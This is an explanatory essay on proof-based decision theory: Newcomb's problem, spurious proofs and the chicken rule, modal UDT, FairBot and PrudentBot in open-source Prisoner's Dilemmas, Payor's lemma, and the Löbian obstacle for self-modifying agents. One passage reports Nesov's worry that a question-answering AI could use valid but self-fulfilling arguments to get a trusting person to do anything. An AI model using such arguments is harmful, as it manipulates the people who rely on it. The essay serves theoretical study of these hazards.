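In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems follow directly from the code of world(). If agent() returns 1, box B is full and the result is $1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, box B is empty and the result is $1,000. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. The agent finds both proofs, returns 1 and gets the $1,000,000.

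Taking both boxes is a logical counterfactual here. Since "agent() = 2" is false, the sentence "agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000" is vacuously true. An agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes in the hope of a billion dollars. One of Slepnev's readers spelled out why this doesn't happen:

1. Suppose the search found a theorem that gave some action a utility different from the one that follows from the code.
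2. The two theorems together would prove that the agent does not take that action.
3. A few more steps would then prove that taking the action yields any sum at all, however large.
4. The agent would therefore return that action, and PA could confirm this by tracing the program's run.
5. PA would then prove both that the agent takes the action and that it does not.

If PA is consistent and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps, this can't happen. Another reader wondered why the agent couldn't follow the same argument, conclude that it will return 1, and so rule out 2. The agent can't do this because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA can also prove what the agent will choose by tracing its run, but the run includes the whole search, so that proof is too long for the search to find.

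Slepnev presented this as an account of what "could" means for a deterministic agent. The agent could take both boxes in the sense that it works out what would follow if it did and never finds a proof that it won't take them. He warned that this works only when an agent reasons about itself and would fail badly if one agent applied it to another.

A commenter added that the argument guarantees the agent the utility it proved for the action it takes, but doesn't show that the other theorem describes what would have happened otherwise. The commenter imagined an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, in a world where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A malicious probability module could assign 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent would then take action 2 and get 5. Both sentences would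 be true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Rewarding the module for assigning high probabilities to true sentences would therefore not make the agent choose well.

### Controlling a program with no parameters

A reader asked what proof search adds to the simpler method of replacing every call to agent() in the world program with a fixed action, running the program, and seeing which action gives the best result. Slepnev conceded that proof search adds little unless the world contains another program that provably returns the same value as agent(). Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) bases its account on that case.

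Slepnev's world() takes no input and its code completely determines its output, so it has no variable that an agent could set to control the outcome, as someone might set the position of a valve. Nesov describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a different program, agent2(), that always gives the same output as agent() but looks nothing like it. An agent that searches the code for calls to agent() finds only the one where it takes the boxes. It then treats the contents of box B as fixed and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

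He thought labelling the agent's action as an input to the world program would make this mistake more tempting, because the prediction would then look independent of the action. He recommended removing all such labels and having the agent work out from the code what depends on its decision. If the agent can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value, it proves the same two theorems as before and takes one box.

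Proof search partly fills the main gap in TDT, which gave no method for drawing its graphs. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a proof about the outcome implicitly locates the agent wherever its program occurs in the world. But the agent still has to find that proof, and no general method can determine whether two programs always give the same output.

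Like Yudkowsky, Nesov holds that a decision can determine something already fixed. The agent may be unable to calculate what world() returns, but its decision makes sentences such as "agent() = 1" true or false. If it has proved that "agent() = 1" implies world() = 1,000,000, then by returning 1 it also makes world() return 1,000,000. Nesov calls a proved statement that justifies an action this way a moral argument. On this view, a designer needs to specify only the utility of the actual world, because the alternatives appear as steps in the agent's proofs. LessWrong's reference page *Ambient decision theory* describes the approach as a variant of UDT that replaces the intuition module with first-order logic.

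### Taking $5 instead of $10

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and it acts as soon as it has proved a utility for each option. If the first proofs it finds show that taking $5 yields a utility of 5 and taking $10 yields 0, it takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes $10, it gets 0" is then vacuously true, because the agent never takes the $10. Forum members call this the five-and-ten problem. They call a proof spurious when it shows that a good action has a bad outcome, and its conclusion is true only because finding the proof leads the agent not to take that action.

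Löb's theorem explains how such a proof could exist. If PA proved the pair of claims, and the agent found that proof first, the agent would take the $5 and both claims would be true. The provability of the claims would therefore imply the claims. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove this implication, and to do so PA would have to prove that the agent finds no other suitable pair of proofs earlier.

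Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten UDT. In March 2012, at the request of Nesov and another forum member, Slepnev gave a complete example, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. He avoided the difficulty about search order by giving the agent a separate proof searcher, Q, that looks for only one theorem. The world pays $5 for action 1 and $10 for anything else. The agent checks whatever proof Q supplies. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as the others, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem in its own way. Q searches for a proof of the following sentence, X:

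*If the agent takes action 1, it gets $5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most $5.*

Slepnev then shows that X is provable:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Q will eventually find it and pass it to the agent.
2. The agent will check the proof, find it valid and take action 1.
3. The agent will then get $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true.
4. The provability of X therefore implies X. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □X → X.
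5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes $5. PA has proved nothing false. PA also proves that refusing action 1 would yield $10. The two results are compatible because together they imply only that the agent takes action 1.

Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious one come true. He saw this as a new danger in an AI that only answers questions, since it could use arguments to get a person who trusts it to do anything. Guaranteeing that its arguments are all valid would therefore not make it safe.

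A programmer could also build a bad searcher by accident. If the world runs a long calculation before it pays the $10, the natural proof that refusing action 1 is better has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

Slepnev didn't know whether a cleverly designed world could also mislead an agent that searches through all proofs in order of length. A reader posted several attempts to design such a world. Slepnev or the reader found errors in the earlier ones, and Slepnev questioned a step in the most elaborate one.

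### The halting oracle and the chicken rule

Slepnev's original agent avoided this problem if its length limit was high enough, because it compared all the theorems it found instead of acting on the first ones. But he disliked the limit, which he called "a magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world program. Removing it would leave an agent that either searches forever or stops at some point and risks acting on a spurious proof.

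*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which he and Nesov published in December 2011, removes the limit by giving the agent an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. To learn whether a sentence has a proof, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches for the proof, and stops only if it finds one, will ever stop. No real computer could do this for every sentence, but with the oracle the order of the search no longer matters.

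The world is now a program U, the agent is a program A inside it, and both can call the oracle. The agent has the source code of both programs and uses a formal system S, such as PA. It follows three steps:

1. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

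Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov had stated it in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If S proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would take it, which would make a theorem of S false. The rule therefore ensures that a sound S never proves that the agent avoids an action, so the agent never uses this step.

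To show that the agent takes only box B in Newcomb's problem, Slepnev proves two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both follow from the code of U without examining A.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S also proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would imply that U() is both 42 and 1,000,000 if A() = 1, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. By the chicken rule, A would then return 1, which would make that theorem false and S unsound. The same argument works for any other wrong number and for action 2.

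Therefore, if S is sound, step 1 is never triggered. In step 2, the agent finds exactly $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and in step 3 it returns 1. The oracle's prediction is the same, so box B is full and U() = 1,000,000.

The same argument shows that the agent avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. If S proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, since in the world's code that option yields 10. The agent would then take the $10. S can't prove Lemma 2, because the proof relies on the soundness of S, so anyone verifying the agent needs a stronger system.

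The agent always takes the action that S proves to be best, if there is one. A commenter at first thought that this solved the problem of describing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because S now has a consistent theory of the consequences of every action. He later found the result less interesting. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyze would give the same theories, but this requires already knowing where the agent occurs in the world.

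### Where the oracle model stops working

Slepnev told a reader that the model worked well for "fair" problems, in which the links between actions and utilities have easy proofs, but not for problems that were even slightly "unfair". For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proof for Newcomb's problem carries over almost unchanged when both players run the same program and have the same payoffs. He thought the case of different programs was moderately difficult. The solutions he knew of, including cooperation through Löb's theorem, favored one outcome in advance. For players with different payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all".

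The difficulty arises partly because the other player may have an oracle too. S can't prove that the other player's oracle won't declare everything provable, because that would amount to proving that S is consistent. The agent may then find no utility for some actions and give up at step 2. A reader suggested giving such actions a utility of zero. Slepnev agreed that the program would run, but he was reluctant to call it optimal in a world where S could not prove what some actions led to. His model also failed in cases where an agent could simulate its own predictor.

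In January 2012, another post, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, identified a problem in step 3. If utilities can be any real numbers, even an oracle can't always tell which of two is larger. The post proposed an agent with no oracle and no chicken rule. The agent collects theorems of the form "A() = a → U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, for a fixed time and then takes the action with the highest u. If the system is sound, the agent gets at least that u, because its choice makes the theorem's condition true. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking one box yields at least $1,000,000. The action the agent takes must then yield at least that much, so it takes one box. A spurious proof that an action yields little does no harm here, since the agent uses only the highest lower bound. But the method brings back the arbitrary time limit that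 the oracle had removed.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated the oracle agent in provability logic, which studies the sign □ without the arithmetic behind it. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explained how to translate such a program into a formula. In her simplest example, the world pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and it otherwise ends up taking action 2. Let a stand for "the agent takes action 1" and u for "the world pays 10". The two programs become:

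- world: u ↔ a
- agent: a ↔ □(a → u)

The double arrow means that the two sides are both true or both false. Substituting a for u in the agent's formula gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA can prove that a implies a, so a is true, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

Suppose instead that action 2 yields 10. Then u is equivalent to "not a", and so is a → u. The agent therefore takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that it doesn't take action 1, which can't happen if PA is consistent. So it takes action 2 and again gets 10.

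Formulas of this kind have a solution whenever each reference to the agent's own choice on the right-hand side is inside a box. An ordinary computer can find the solution and determine whether it is true, so people can calculate what an agent with an impossible oracle would do. Researchers wrote a program to do this, and it exposed a mistake in a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard.

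The general agent, modal UDT, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its actions in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds none for any outcome, it takes a default action. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, in which a lone defector gets 3, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each agent gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. The agent finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

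Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule because its search order serves the same purpose. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false premise. The agent first searches for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, so it would take either the ruled-out action or another one with such a proof. It can take the ruled-out action only if PA is inconsistent. Otherwise, it would take the other action and, if PA is sound, get the best outcome. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that analyzed this sort of search.

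An agent that uses an oracle to check proofs needs some protection of this kind. Suppose the agent would refuse an action if it learned that it provably refuses that action. Then, roughly, the provability of the refusal implies the refusal, so by Löb's theorem the refusal is provable. The agent therefore refuses the action even in a simple world where that action has the highest utility.

A problem is called fair if PA proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. For every fair problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, makes modal UDT choose the best action. One such axiom lists the outcome of each action, but a sufficiently strong assumption about PA's consistency is always enough. A designer therefore doesn't need to know the best action in advance, only how strong a system to use.

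But no single proof system is strong enough for every fair problem. For any version of modal UDT, someone can design a world that rewards agents more for acting differently from that version, much like the problem in which the predictor simulated TDT. One possible remedy is to strengthen the proof system each time the search fails, so that the agent can prove that its earlier searches found nothing. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that such an agent can still earn less than a program that always returns the same action, if the world contains a predictor that uses a strong enough proof system.

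### Attempts to separate real consequences from spurious ones

The chicken rule protects an agent's reasoning about itself, but it is not a general theory of what would have happened if a program had returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein show this by using proof-based UDT to evaluate a program that always returns "Low". The actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med would pay 3. If the search considers Med before High, it returns Med as the program's best action. Slepnev had warned of this kind of failure in 2010.

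Several people suggested making the agent occasionally act at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev replied that the result depends on whether the agent's copies share the same randomness. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes but has a 1% chance of switching each time it runs. If the predictor's copy switches independently, box B is full 1% of the time whatever the agent in the room does. Taking one box then looks worth $10,000 and taking both looks worth $11,000, as they would to a CDT agent. If the two copies always switch together, taking one box looks worth $1,000,000 and taking both looks worth $1,000. But to assume that they switch together, the designer must tell the agent which parts of the world are its copies, which the proof search was supposed to discover.

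Another idea, from a reader of the halting-oracle post, was to reject "P → Q" if the shortest way to prove it was to refute P or to prove Q. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to lengthen some proofs. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant later conjectured informally that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

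Since mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, action 1 ought to pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. According to its code, PA must have proved that action 1 yields 10.
2. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the world pays 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
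4. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although a program that always took action 1 would get 10. The argument doesn't refute the supposition that the agent takes action 1, and PA can't refute it either, so a chicken rule would never apply. According to the post, intuition is right here, and the agent would not really have got 0 by taking action 1.

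Worlds with chance raise a further difficulty. The agent would have to calculate the expected utility of each action on the supposition that it takes that action, but for every action except one, that supposition is logically false and has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a theory of such suppositions might need to specify which laws of logic fail when a program is supposed to return something other than its actual output, and how that failure affects other programs. They were not sure that these questions were meaningful or that a satisfactory general method existed.

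## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Slepnev's oracle agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both players ran the same program, but he had no general answer for two different programs, a case he had worked on in 2010. Game theorists had been studying programs that read each other's source code since the 1980s, and their simplest solution worked only between exact copies.

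### Program equilibrium

In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other programs' source code and then moves on its player's behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The usual argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails when the other player's program can read yours, because changing your program may change the other program's move.

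*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested in the 1980s that players modeled as computer programs could exchange their code before a game. Binmore himself thought cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered this approach in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium".

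Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. It contains a copy of its own source code, using a standard programming trick called quining. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

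CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text, not behavior. If two people write it with slightly different code, their versions defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to decide in advance which programs belonged on it.

Simulating the opponent fails if both programs do it, even though it looks more flexible. The first program has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

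### Slepnev's two puzzles

Slepnev instead proposed that each program search for a proof about the other. His 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice* begins with a simpler puzzle about a single program. The program checks all proofs up to some enormous length and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. Otherwise it returns 0.

The program returns 1 because of Löb's theorem. By that theorem, a system that proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable", also proves P. Let P be "the program returns 1". The program's code makes it return 1 if P has a proof, so □P → P is provable. P is therefore provable too, and the program finds the proof.

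In the harder puzzle, programs A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both make the same move, and otherwise defects. The programs can differ in their code, proof systems and limits on proof length. Slepnev was formalizing Yudkowsky's suggestion that an agent should cooperate if and only if it expects the other player to cooperate if and only if it does. Slepnev thought the programs would cooperate, but warned readers that he had studied the relevant logic for only four days.

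The length limits were the hard part of the proof, which Slepnev (as Cousin it) posted on the forum's wiki. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but these programs must stop searching at some point. Slepnev repeated the proof of the theorem with a rising series of limits, because proving that a proof exists can take more space than the limit on the original proof allows. One step requires a proof that mentions one of the limits to fit within that same limit. When a reader asked how this was possible, Slepnev answered that the proof's length depends on how complicated the limit is to compute, not on how large it is, and that a short program can compute a very large number.

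Many commenters confused what is true with what the programs can prove. One argued that if both searches failed, both programs would defect, and since they would be making the same move, they should cooperate instead. He suggested adding a line to make them do so. But a program with that line would cooperate with everyone, including programs that always defect. The original program defects against those, because it could cooperate only by proving something false. It can't use this argument itself, because it can't prove that its proof system is reliable.

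Slepnev guessed that a successful proof would have a length of about 10,000, so the program would have to try some 2^10,000 candidates. A commenter estimated that a home computer could search up to length 50 and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. Slepnev replied that a program could try cleverer methods first, as long as it ran the full search when they failed. The opponent would then need to prove only that these methods lead either to cooperation or to the full search. He conceded that the program would still have to complete the full search against an opponent that always defects.

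### FairBot

The forum's 2013 post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Slepnev's 2010 post with the program now called FairBot. Barasz and colleagues, who developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, define it as follows:

*Cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise, defect.*

To show that two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs, let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". PA can then reason as follows:

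1. □B → A and □A → B. Each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two statements in step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate is also a proof that each one does.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

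Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, although that outcome also seems consistent, since both would defect if they found no proofs. The theorem leads to cooperation because FairBot looks for proofs of cooperation and defects only by default. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same five steps would prove that both defect. The designer has therefore favored cooperation in advance, and Slepnev said the same of all the solutions he knew.

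Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and could get 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this argument, proving first that the programs cooperate and then that neither player gains by switching.

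Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. If one version added to PA the axiom that PA is consistent and another added the axiom that it is not, they would still cooperate. They only need to share enough axioms for the Löbian argument to work. But the version with the false axiom can be exploited. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, even though that program actually defects.

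### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to avoid this loss, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

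PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second test and PrudentBot defects against it.

The stronger system is there to let PrudentBot cooperate with itself:

1. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates.
2. If PA is consistent, it has no such proof, because it can read in DefectBot's code that DefectBot defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against DefectBot.
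3. This argument assumes that PA is consistent. PA+1 can carry it out, but PA can't.
4. Each PrudentBot therefore passes the other's second test, and PA can verify the proof in PA+1.
5. Each now cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as two FairBots would, so both cooperate.

FairBot also defects against DefectBot for the reason in steps 1 and 2, so it passes PrudentBot's second test and the two cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent does, so it is as safe as FairBot.

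The table gives the payoff to the program in each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Some readers may think it unkind to exploit a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues reply with a facetious example about a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak. It almost certainly won't, so it acts as CooperateBot, but nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting their friends. The example shows that a player whose move doesn't depend on yours may be just part of the environment. It is less persuasive when the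 unconditional cooperator is a person, but they would answer that caring about that person's welfare changes the payoffs, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. The moves of such a program depend only on which statements are provable about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y" and ⊥ for a contradiction, their definitions are:

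- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

Here ¬ means "not", so ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent. As with modal UDT, a computer can work out from two such formulas how the programs will play against each other. Two of the paper's authors wrote software to do this and used it to check their results.

A modal agent treats opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike, even if their code differs, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must check how its opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does, if it is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. An agent that considers only how opponents treat it can't tell the two apart, so it has to cooperate with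 both.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" does not identify a useful sense in which any modal agent is the best one. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One such agent is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. Other opponents are too complicated for a given agent to predict. For example, the programs in one family resemble FairBot but rely on increasingly strong assumptions about consistency. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the later members of this family.

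"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" argues that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot by chance, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents likely to arise. It acknowledges that how to make this argument formal is an open question.

### Shorter proofs and random simulations

The paper assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit, but notes that its results should also hold for searches with a large enough limit. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a general theorem for bounded searches in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Roughly, if a system proves that P is true whenever P has a proof within a certain length, then the system proves P, provided that the length limit is large enough. Programs with finite memory and time can therefore cooperate without having identical code, although the theorem doesn't make the proofs quick to find.

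Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a simpler route to cooperation that James Payor discovered. Payor's lemma states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, it also proves x. Critch reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The statement □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it has verified that it will. The lemma requires the group to cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof is six lines long:

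1. x → (□x → x). This is true of any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3, so the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). The group has now verified that it is trustworthy.
6. x. By line 3, the group cooperates.

The companion post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves cooperation among three or more agents this way. According to the post, a proof through Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. Payor's proof is shorter because it doesn't need the self-referential sentence that Löb's theorem uses.

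For two players, the new method gives a program equivalent to FairBot. Suppose that program A searches for a proof in PA that if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates, and that A cooperates with B if it finds one. If PA proves that B cooperates, it also proves this conditional statement, so A cooperates. Conversely, if A cooperates, PA can verify A's successful search and prove that A cooperates. Combined with the conditional statement, this proves that B cooperates. A therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that B does, as a commenter on the companion post pointed out. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post of March 2026, recommended this program as an alternative to FairBot because its cooperation is easier to reason about. A follow-up that July, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, acknowledged that the two are the same.

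Caspar Oesterheld found a way to use simulation without the infinite regress. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a conference paper of 2025, describes his εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. The expected number of runs is 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%.

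The drawback is that other players can exploit the program a little. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects against it averages 3ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 2ε, which is less than the 2 from cooperating as long as ε is below one half. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot. *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post, argues that proofs are still a better method because they avoid long chains of simulations, but proofs may be unavailable if the opponent is a large neural network.

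In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld then showed that his program can cooperate with FairBot, which is proof-based. If PA proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, so his program's simulation of FairBot also returns cooperation and his program copies it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates, whatever random numbers it draws.

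### The Löbian obstacle

The theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate also makes it hard for a machine to trust an improved version of itself. A "tiling" agent builds similar or slightly better agents, which build others in turn. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* credits the research to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who refined it at two MIRI workshops, including the April 2013 workshop that produced the modal agents.

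Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses T and follows the same rule:

1. The agent can see from the successor's code that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that the actions it takes will in fact be safe.
3. It therefore needs T to prove "if T proves that this action is safe, it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
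4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance. This would defeat the purpose of building a successor to handle situations the agent cannot foresee. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor's proofs the Löbian obstacle.

FairBot avoids the obstacle because its own code makes the required statement true. Two FairBots cooperate because they find a proof that they will, whereas proving that a bridge is safe has no effect on whether it is.

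The agent can check that its successor follows the same rule, and so will act on proofs, but this check doesn't establish that what the successor proves is true. Building the successor based on this check alone would break the agent's own rule.

One partial solution is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor has. If the agent's axioms include the statement that whatever T proves about safety is true, the agent can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents with an even weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such extra axioms can pass through only ten generations, and each generation can prove less than the last, even though self-modification was meant to improve the agent.

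Another approach is to give up certainty. Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not prove that such agents would approve their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT. These agents are closer to the ones Yudkowsky and Dai had in mind than an agent that needs a proof before it acts.

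However, Löb's theorem fails for probable beliefs, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate fails too. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post from November 2025, explains that a person can be confident that their belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely. The post also finds that agents that use Löb's theorem to look for the best provable consequence of each action are fragile, because whether they cooperate can depend on the strength of their proof systems. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) raised the hope that Payor's lemma would still hold for probabilities and restore cooperation, but the 2025 post could not yet derive a general decision procedure from it. Critch's rule applies to a game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating, which an agent facing an arbitrary decision can't rely on.

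### Opponents whose code is hidden or hard to read

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues think people's ability to read each other bears only the slightest resemblance to this exchange. They say governments and corporations may be closer, but don't consider it straightforward to apply the theorems there either. They claim to have shown only that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

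Given this concession, the theorems can't be read as predictions about people. The objection is weaker for software, because one program can send another its complete code. The receiving program would still need evidence that this was the code actually running, and even then the code might be too complicated to prove anything about.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relaxes the assumption of perfect access by studying games with partial as well as full transparency. It uses a chosen library of programs and lists all the equilibria in which players pick from that library, possibly at random. An equilibrium on the list might not survive if a player could submit a program from outside the library.

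### Several ways to agree

Program equilibrium also does not determine which agreement the players should reach. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, though they do worse than two FairBots. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer can reasonably favor mutual cooperation, but other games have several good outcomes that the players rank differently. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but don't solve that problem.

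Suppose programs A and B can divide $100 in two ways. Split X gives A $60 and B $40, and split Y does the reverse. Each program names a split, and they get nothing unless they name the same one. A first searches for a proof that B will name X, and names X if it finds one. Otherwise, A searches for a proof that B will name Y, and names Y if it finds one. If both searches fail, A names nothing. B follows the same procedure but starts with Y.

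Both programs prefer $40 to nothing, yet they get nothing. B names X only after its first search has failed. PA can't prove that such a search fails, because this would amount to proving its own consistency, so A finds no proof that B names X. For the same reason, B finds no proof that A names Y. B names Y only if it has found that proof, so if PA is sound, it can't prove that B names Y, and A's second search also fails. B's second search fails in the same way.

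If both programs searched for X first, the FairBot proof would also apply here, and they would agree on X. But A's designer would then get $60 and B's only $40, so B's designer would prefer both programs to start with Y. The designers would have to bargain before their programs could agree.

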